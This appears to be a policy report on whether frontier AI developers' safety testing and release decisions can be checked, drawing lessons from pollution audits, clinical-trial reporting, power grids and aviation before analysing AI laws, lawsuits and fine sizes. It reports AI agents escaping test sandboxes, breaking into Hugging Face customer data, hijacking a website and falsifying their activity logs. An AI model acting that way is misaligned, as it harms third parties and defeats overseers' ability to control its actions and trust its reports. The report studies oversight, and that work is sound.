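An incident report can reveal problems with how a company or evaluator runs its tests. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI said that Sol was involved in only two of them, and that AISI had given the models live internet access and turned off Sol's safeguards against cyberattacks.

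These counts do not show that Mythos was more dangerous than Sol, because testers may have run one model far more often than the other. Incident reports also depend on someone noticing the incident and deciding to disclose it.

Leaks can show what executives knew and why they acted, which companies seldom publish. The emails from OpenAI employees, for example, showed that executives had put the release schedule ahead of a request for better monitoring. But leaks are a biased sample, because employees have little reason to leak a memo showing that the company followed its rules, and newspapers have little reason to print one.

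Staff may also be afraid to speak. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement. If a whistleblower goes to the authorities instead of a newspaper, the public may never hear about any investigation that follows.

### Decisions that stay hidden

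Most of these sources cover released models and results that somebody chose to publish. They reveal much less about cancelled models, models that only staff use, and rules a company has waived.

| Source | Tests of released models | Cancelled models | Internal use | Waived rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Usually, as selected by the developer | Rarely | In part | Only if the developer admits it |
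| Outside evaluation | Sometimes in detail | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Scorecard | Mostly what companies disclose | Rarely | Little | Mainly changes to published rules |
| Incident report | Only if something went wrong | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Leak or whistleblower | Occasionally | Occasionally | Occasionally | Occasionally |

GPT-6.1 Astra is one of the few cancelled models the public knows about, and a newspaper was the first to report the cancellation. OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it works on the faults. Jackson points out that outsiders have to take the company's word for this. Without a list of cancelled models, nobody can calculate what share of flagged models developers held back. Government reviews do not help outsiders either, because the White House has not published its testing framework.

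### Conditions for independent evaluators

In September 2026 several chief executives called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, responded with a public letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

- **Independence:** AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on what it finds. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
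- **Several evaluators:** Each company should admit more than one organisation, with expertise in different risks, and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with staff.
- **Openness:** Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may request redactions only for a limited time and for reasons such as security or privacy. Evaluators should also be able to speak directly to the board.
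- **Protection from retaliation:** An evaluator should not face a lawsuit or lose its funding because it reached an unflattering conclusion.
- **Access:** Evaluators should see the same systems, data and offices as senior employees who do similar work, and talk to staff in private.

Apollo's three days with Astra fall far short of the last condition. Six companies agreed to engage auditors by the end of December. Those auditors could meet all five conditions, but the agreement does not require them to.

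The conditions would let evaluators discover waived rules and risky internal use, but they would not require a company to act on a finding or explain why it had not. The Belfer researchers identified the same gap. The letter also leaves companies free to refuse the conditions, although its signatories want such conditions standardised and enforced.

### A minimum record of each decision

To make release decisions checkable, a developer would have to disclose at least five things:

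1. Every model that reaches final safety testing, including those it later cancels or keeps for its own staff.
2. The planned release date, users and safeguards, and the version of the safety framework in force. The company would have to record these before it had the results.
3. The main results before and after safeguards, from its own tests and from outsiders, with the date on which the decision-makers received them.
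4. The decision, the reasons for it, and any rule that the company waived or reinterpreted.
5. Its response to each serious outside finding, even if it decided to do nothing.

A company could disclose all this without publishing dangerous test questions or revealing its plans to competitors. It could give each entry to an independent evaluator right after writing it, and publish the entry after the launch or cancellation. It could also immediately publish a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's text, so that readers could later check that the text had not changed. The evaluator would still need to inspect records of computing use, because a large training run could reveal a model that the company had left off the list.

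For GPT-6.1 Astra, such a record would show whether OpenAI set its alignment standard before it saw the results, and how far the model fell short. It would also show whether executives considered a limited release, and which faults OpenAI fixed before it launched GPT-6.2.

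## Self-assessment with and without penalties in other industries

Even a complete record of that kind could not show how a developer would have acted under different rules. Researchers have come closer to an answer in older industries, where many companies do similar work and somebody measures the results. They have studied chemical companies, factories and clinical trials. The histories of electricity and aviation are weaker evidence because they offer fewer comparisons, but they involve rare, severe failures like those people fear from AI.

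### Chemical companies without sanctions

American chemical companies started the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed after accidents such as the gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations imposed such programmes only in industries that the public distrusted or considered unsafe.

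The chemical industry's trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets. The pollution code called for continuing cuts in waste but didn't specify how large they should be. Every year a company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

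*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. The programme had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The study used the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

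Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and then improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report great progress even if the programme had contributed nothing.

The study's main weakness is that companies chose whether to join the programme. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test had little statistical power, because it relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The study therefore provides no evidence that the programme helped its members, but its evidence that the programme made them worse is weaker. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, and the data did not cover accidents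 or worker safety. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members kept to their earlier pace, so the programme may have led non-members to improve by drawing attention to them.

Responsible Care relied mainly on peer pressure, which seems to have been too weak. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains that failed self-regulation often harms the whole industry, which tempts each company to leave the effort to others. Membership can also protect a careless company, because outsiders find it harder to tell members apart.

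King and Lenox contrast this with nuclear power, where a similar industry body had a better reputation. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations assessed its members' plants and twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Peer pressure backed by a penalty worked there, but the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less economic competition, so the penalty may not be the only reason.

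Cunningham had already described Responsible Care's collective action problems in *Policing Pollution* (1994). The industry later replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concludes that effective programmes discipline their members through outside pressure, such as the threat of government regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

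### Promises made under a regulator's eye

Responsible Care does not show whether self-policing works better when a regulator is watching. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces fines for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out which of those that had committed to police themselves later complied better.

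Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions, and less likely if they had a poor compliance record. The researchers concluded that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

The chance of being caught seems to have mattered most here. The result on threats gives some support to the worry that penalties produce empty promises. But a company that volunteers without a threat may care more about compliance, in which case it would have behaved better under any rules. This is the study's main weakness, since threats and inspections were not randomly assigned.

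The finding on competitors is directly relevant to the game between two developers, because a company that expects regulators to watch its rivals too has less reason to fear that restraint will put it at a disadvantage.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided the problem of companies choosing their own group. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons a year and reports to the regulator. The penalties looked severe, because the regulator could close a plant that skipped its audit and strike off an auditor who cheated.

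In practice, a plant could shop around for a lenient auditor. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements. The regulator considered the audit reports useless and gave them little more than a formal review.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The other plants kept the existing system.

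| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed rate that covered the cost of measuring |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | An independent agency, which repeated a random 20% without warning |
| What accurate reports earned | Nothing extra | Higher pay, from the second year |
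| Penalties for polluting | Set by the regulator | The same |

Near the end of the second year, the independent agencies also repeated measurements at plants under the usual system. They found that 29% of audit readings there falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Auditors under the reformed system were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the reform did not succeed merely by attracting better auditors.

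About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

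The 'way the regulator punished violations probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over. The worst polluters were therefore the most likely to be punished if they reported honestly, and they were the ones that cleaned up.

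The penalties were the same for both groups, so the trial changed only the chance that the regulator would learn the truth. In the formula for the two developers, it raised *p* and left the fine *F* unchanged. It did not test honest audits without penalties, so it cannot show that good information alone would have been enough.

The trial also can't fully separate the effect of the auditor's independence from the effects of the checks and the pay, because the plants got all the changes as one package. Other results give some hints about these separate effects. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. Under the usual system, auditors became more accurate after an agency had recently rechecked one of their clients, which suggests that fear of being caught made them more careful.

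Part of the fall in pollution also came from a few plants with extreme readings. When the researchers capped the highest values, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they thought the extreme readings were genuine. They also warned that the benefits might fade if the checkers began to collude with auditors. The trial is still the best evidence in this field that companies respond to an audit they do not control. The frontier developers that have agreed to engage auditors will choose and pay them, as Gujarat's plants did under the usual system.

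### Clinical trials and unused fines

A penalty can also exist for years without anyone paying it. Since 2007, US law has required sponsors to post the results of many clinical trials on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of completion. Rules issued a decade later allowed fines of $10,000 a day. Before fining a sponsor, the FDA must send a formal notice and give the sponsor 30 days to correct the problem.

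DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) followed the registry month by month in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*. The journalist Julie Steenhuysen reported that they analysed 4,209 trials with results due between March 2018 and September 2019, and that sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them. Sponsors had posted results for 64%, including late reports, according to InSight+'s *Reporting trial results non compliance goes unpunished*. The researchers thought poor compliance probably reflected a lack of enforcement.

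FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (April 2026) reports that the FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* lists no fine in any of the eight cases. The agency rejected a petition from campaigners for fines but agreed to make the preliminary notices public, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. Two more companies received letters in October, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

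A sponsor has little reason to fear a fine. In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack complete results. Eight notices among 3,000 trials is about 0.27%. The first fine cannot exceed $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. Even if every notice had led to that fine, the expected cost would have been about $27 per trial. Daily fines could raise that cost, and the government can withhold research grants, but a sponsor familiar with the agency's record would expect neither.

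The legal duty may still have had some effect without the fines. Three studies allow rough comparisons:

- *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* covers trials whose sponsors mostly had no legal duty to post results there.
- *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers a broader group of trials than the law does, and compares them with trials under US mandates.
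- *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs that the law covered with trials that it did not.

| Trials | Legal duty to post results | Share with results posted |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty British universities, 2020 | Almost none | About 10% |
| Seven California universities, completed 2014–2017 | Some | 46% |
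| Trials under US mandates, cited in the California study | Yes | 77% |
| Trials due March 2018 to September 2019 | Yes | 64% |
| Trials very likely under the law, FDA analysis of 2026 | Yes | 70% |
| Trials behind drug approvals, before the law | No | 10% |
| Trials behind drug approvals, after the law | Yes | 100% |

The last figure in the table comes from only 41 trials, all of which supported drugs that the FDA approved. Sponsors posted 78% of the results within 30 days of approval. Those companies badly wanted the agency's approval while it was examining the same data, whereas a sponsor whose drug has failed is no longer seeking approval for it.

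The groups differ in many ways besides the law, so the table cannot measure the law's effect precisely. It still suggests that a clear public duty gets many organisations to comply even if nobody enforces it. About a third of results were still missing, though. Negative results matter most to a doctor choosing a drug, and FDA (2026) warned that companies often fail to disclose them.

### Electricity standards before and after 2003

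On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees while a failed alarm system left operators at the utility FirstEnergy unaware of the danger. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The industry's own council had maintained reliability standards since the 1960s, but they were voluntary. The two governments' task force found that FirstEnergy had violated several of the standards, and its first recommendation was to make them compulsory and add penalties.

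Congress did so in 2005. Since June 2007, companies that break a standard have faced fines, initially up to $1 million a day, with the maximum since rising with inflation. The industry body still drafts the standards, but a federal regulator approves them and can order changes. This arrangement resembles the second stage of the standards body that Hassabis proposed for AI.

How much the penalties helped is hard to tell, because they came with compulsory audits and new equipment and applied to every large utility at once, which left no comparison group. Large blackouts are also rare. The Northeast's previous one on a similar scale was in 1965, 38 years earlier. If such failures happened at random once every 38 years on average, there would be a 59% chance of none in any 20-year period, so even two decades without one would be weak evidence that the new rules worked.

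Preparing power plants for extreme cold is a somewhat better comparison, because the compulsory standards did not require it at first. After a freeze shut down plants in Texas and neighbouring states in 2011, federal and industry staff recommended better protection but left it voluntary. In February 2021 cold shut down Texas plants again. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and over 200 people died. Compulsory cold-weather standards followed. The 2021 storm was colder and longer than the 2011 one, so some plants might have failed even with better protection. But their owners had known about the danger for ten years, and the warning and the risk to their reputations had not led enough of them to act.

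### Aircraft that Boeing helped to certify

In aviation, the regulator has the strongest penalty, because an airliner cannot enter service without approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA lacks the staff to check every part of a new design, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of this work on its behalf.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from a competing Airbus model, and wanted airlines to be able to fly it without expensive pilot training in simulators. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single sensor. The software did this wrongly on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

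In 2020, an investigation by a US House of Representatives committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result. The company later made the software more powerful, and key FAA officials did not know that either. In a 2016 survey, 39% of responding Boeing employees who worked on the delegated checks perceived potential undue pressure.

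An internal test had produced a warning that the FAA could have acted on, but the information never reached the officials who needed it. The risk of legal liability had not made Boeing disclose the warning. In 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. The weak points were the low chance of being caught and the position of employees who checked their own employer's work. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve those employees individually and by adding penalties for managers who interfere with them.

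People study the 737 MAX because it crashed, so it is a biased example. Manufacturers' employees had done work delegated by the regulator for decades while flying became much safer. The case shows that a regulator with full power over a release can still fail if it relies on the company for its facts, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### How well the lessons fit frontier AI

Frontier AI has only a handful of leading companies, which ought to help because a few companies can watch each other more easily than 1,500 can. The nuclear institute benefited from its small membership, but nuclear operators were under less pressure to take each other's customers. Frontier developers compete for the same users, so an executive who criticises a rival's safety may seem to be promoting their own product.

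The kinds of companies that join may also differ by industry. Responsible Care attracted heavier polluters, while the first companies to sign the White House AI commitments scored higher than those that signed later. Companies using a program's good reputation to hide poor conduct may therefore be a smaller problem in AI, although the scores measured what companies disclosed.

When there are fewer reports, a larger share of them also needs to be checked. A team of auditors in Gujarat could inspect up to 15 plants a year. If the team falsified every report and each plant had a 20% chance of being measured again, it would escape every check only 3.5% of the time. At the same rate of checking, a developer that misreported its tests on three models a year would escape 51% of the time. Randomly checking a fifth of the reports would therefore be too little, and an evaluator would have to check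 nearly every frontier release.

Frontier releases also come quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. The FDA's list records a response letter in six of its eight cases, about three and a half to ten months after the formal notice. A penalty process that slow could end after the developer had replaced the model, so checks would have to take place before launch or while the model was still in use. A later fine could still affect how the company treated its next model.

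The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. In Gujarat, a second team could visit the same outlet within weeks and measure the same pollutant against a legal limit. OpenAI and UK AISI got opposite results from their tests of GPT-6 Astra, and neither had necessarily made a mistake. A regulator that punished OpenAI for the difference would have been punishing it for using a different test. Rechecks would work better on narrower questions, such as whether the company ran the test it described and whether the same code gives the same score. Like the deadline for trial results, rules on these points are clear enough to enforce before scientists agree on how dangerous a model is.

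Severe harm from AI may also be too rare to guide companies or regulators. A factory's pollution shows up whenever it is measured honestly, so a regulator can act on ordinary failings. The fault in the 737 MAX killed nobody until the first crash. A developer could likewise release several flagged models without a disaster and conclude that its tests were too cautious. The damage from a catastrophe might exceed everything the company owned, and a fine would come too late. The nuclear institute dealt with this by assessing how plants operated instead of waiting for accidents. Inspectors of AI companies could do the same, but they know much less about which practices prevent a disaster, and a developer might follow every practice they checked and still release a dangerous model.

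## What legal enforcement adds

A law can require a developer to test its models, follow its own safety rules and disclose what it finds, and it can give officials the power to stop a release. Only that power takes the decision away from the developer. The three requirements make a bad decision easier to notice or more expensive, so their effect depends on how likely a company is to be caught and how much it would then have to pay.

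### What the laws contain

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure and on a company's own rules. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers must describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the bill sets no particular standards. When a large developer launches a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It can do this in a system card, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains. The public does not see those summaries.

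New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU AI Act goes further for the most capable general-purpose models by requiring developers to test them and letting officials take a model off the market. The New York column below gives the terms agreed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and the EU column gives the terms adopted in 2024.

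| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | Indirect: the company describes its assessments and chooses the tests | Indirect, as in California | Yes, including attempts to make the model misbehave |
| Duty to follow its own rules | Yes | Yes | Only through a code of practice that companies may sign |
| Duty to disclose | To the public and the state | To the public and the state | Mostly to the EU's AI Office |
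| Power to stop a release | No | No | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, through the AI Office |

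California and New York both adopted much smaller fines than their legislators first proposed. Late amendments cut California's maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's original bill would have allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the industry association CCIA.

California had also considered a power much closer to licensing. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, included compulsory audits and prohibitions on deployment, according to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026). SB 53 does not include either measure.

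### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had its first public test in early February 2026, about five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework called for such models to have misalignment safeguards, meant to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI did not appear to have these safeguards in place before the launch. If so, OpenAI violated SB 53 as well as its own framework.

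OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the model's system card. OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only when a model had High cybersecurity abilities "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but said it had no definitive way to measure it.

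Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the same documents and found nothing ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy because an older, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks without help. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI's timing is hard to defend. It published its clarification alongside the model that benefited from it, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had always read the rule that way. OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently from Anthropic, which had applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a danger. Reading the rule as linking safeguards to autonomy has some logic, though, because a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer opportunities for sabotage.

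The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December it had announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex. It may have accepted OpenAI's reading or decided the case was not worth bringing, or it may still be investigating. Other developers therefore have no ruling on whether a company may decide what its own rule means when it launches a model.

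#### Missing risk ratings

The Midas Project's next complaint was simpler. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. In it, the company promised to give each new model a tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these tiers.

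OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed both models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explained how its practices fit the legal requirements. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment of loss of control, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environment that summer.

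This complaint would be easier to judge than the first because officials would not need to measure autonomy. They would have to decide whether OpenAI had promised a rating and whether it had produced one. They might still accept that an internal rating was enough, or that the Preparedness Framework served the same purpose.

### Why SB 53 missed the agent intrusions

On 10 August 2026, a State Assembly committee held a hearing on the break-in at Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

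A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
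- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, and the late amendments had added an injury requirement to some of these categories. Deception is a closer fit, because the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs and their test was designed to measure hacking. But Snow evidently did not think the incident met that standard either. The duty to publish a report at launch did not apply, since OpenAI never meant to release the models.

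Later that month OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's proposed definition of an incident, which covers conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and "compromise the third party’s confidential information". The Hugging Face break-in would qualify because agents got into five customer datasets. An agent that hijacked a website without touching confidential data might not. Mission Local cites a report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May.

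Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. The bill would also have required yearly audits and a way to shut models down. A yearly audit might have found the weak sandboxes, but it could easily have come too early or too late.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in and the company's testing practices. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites on its title page the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, broke its internal policies and misled the public about its precautions.

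OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab had found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The investigation has already produced information that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests. It had told the public about 27 incidents. The two counts may use different definitions, and some incidents may have been minor. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, so even the subpoenas did not produce a full account.

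The suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be 80 × $2,500 × 2, or $400,000. But courts can instead count violations by the number of misleading statements or the number of people who received them, which can make the total much larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related advertising law for misleading marketing of pelvic implants.

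A court order could affect releases more than the money does. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI stop the practices he considers unlawful. If the judge required stronger sandboxes before any further cyberattack tests, OpenAI would have to build them before it could finish assessing its next model.

### How large a fine would have to be

A fine gives a company a reason to hold back a model if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from releasing now. Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by releasing a flagged model now instead of waiting two months, and has a 20% chance of paying SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million. The expected fine is $200,000 (0.20 × $1 million). At the same 20% chance, the fine would have to exceed $250 million ($50 million ÷ 0.20) to outweigh the gain.

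More inspectors would not close this gap. Even if the company were certain to be caught, it would pay $1 million and keep $49 million. The expected cost of $200,000 equals what the company gains by avoiding about six hours of the two-month delay. Separate violations can add up, but at these odds there would have to be more than 250, each carrying the maximum penalty, for the expected cost to exceed the gain.

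The same fine can still enforce a cheap duty. If a risk report costs $100,000 in staff time, a company that expects to lose $200,000 by skipping it is better off writing it. So SB 53's penalties are better suited to getting documents published than to holding back a valuable model. The Midas Project's complaint about the missing tiers suggests that the penalties may not always get documents published either, perhaps because companies put the chance of a fine well below 20%.

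According to ARI, SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so officials have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and their own suspicions. The final amendments also limited whistleblower protections to employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports. The amendments removed protection for contractors. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Regulators in other industries have also gone years without using their power to fine companies.

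An official finding could hurt a company in ways other than the fine. If a ruling that OpenAI had broken a safety law cost it $300 million in lost business, a 20% chance of that ruling would mean an expected loss of $60 million, more than the gain in the example. The small fine would then matter mainly because it came with a credible public judgement, which a complaint from a campaign group does not provide.

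### Turnover fines, stop orders and liability

A fine set as a share of turnover grows with the company. For a developer with annual revenue of $30 billion, the EU's maximum of 3% would be $900 million. With a 20% chance of paying it, the expected cost would be $180 million, well above the $50 million gain. The fine would outweigh the gain at any chance above 5.6%. But regulators seldom impose the maximum. If the Commission fined the company a tenth of it, the expected cost would fall to $18 million. Turnover is also a poor basis for fining a start-up that has little revenue but expects large profits from one powerful model.

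Making a company surrender its profits, which the California suit also seeks, deters little by itself. A company with a 20% chance of having to give up a $50 million gain still keeps $40 million on average.

Orders to withdraw a model have the same weakness if they come after launch and officials act in only a fifth of cases. They also come too late if the developer has published the model's weights. By contrast, a company that must wait for approval gains nothing until officials agree. A poorly staffed regulator would then delay releases instead of failing to act on them. Requiring approval can also do harm, since a mistaken refusal keeps a safe and useful model from everyone who would have used it.

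Civil liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, without a regulator having to choose the right threshold in advance. It can also apply to models that were never released. Suppose the flagged model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million, twice the gain from early release, so a company that had to pay for all of it would wait. If the company could pay only $3 billion before going bankrupt, its expected cost would be $30 million and it would release the model. If victims also had only an even chance of proving their case, its expected cost would fall to $15 million.

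| Consequence in the invented example | Expected cost to the developer | Outweighs a $50 million gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of $1 million, 20% chance | $200,000 | No |
| Fine of 3% of $30 billion turnover, 20% chance | $180 million | Yes |
| Surrender of the profit, 20% chance | $10 million | No |
| Order to withdraw at launch, 20% chance | $10 million | No |
| Approval required before release | The whole gain, until officials approve | Yes |
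| Liability for damage, company able to pay $3 billion | $30 million | No |

Liability is therefore weakest for the catastrophes that capability thresholds are meant to prevent, and works better for smaller, more frequent harms that a developer can pay for in full. Lawmakers could strengthen it by requiring insurance. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster might insist on seeing the test results, although it would need some way to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened.

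State officials are already using general laws on deception and product safety against OpenAI. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida sued the company over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation plus damages. The ten counts include negligence and product liability. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that the state also wants to hold Altman personally liable. A successful personal claim could change an executive's incentives more than a company fine, which shareholders pay.

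The Florida suit came weeks before OpenAI was expected to file to go public. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must tell investors about its important legal risks, and they can sue if it misleads them. A developer preparing to go public therefore has another reason to avoid a release that might bring a lawsuit. But investors also want growth, and a company can disclose a risk in its prospectus without committing to reduce it.

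### Bills for federal review

Congress has considered several ways to give the US government more power over frontier models. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would require audits of frontier developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also require developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports. Such a bill could weaken the deterrent effect of state laws even before it passed, since a company might expect a state law to become unenforceable before the state finished a case against the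 company.

A Senate draft went further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, so a court could find a company at fault even if it had kept every promise in its own framework. The draft would also override state AI laws.

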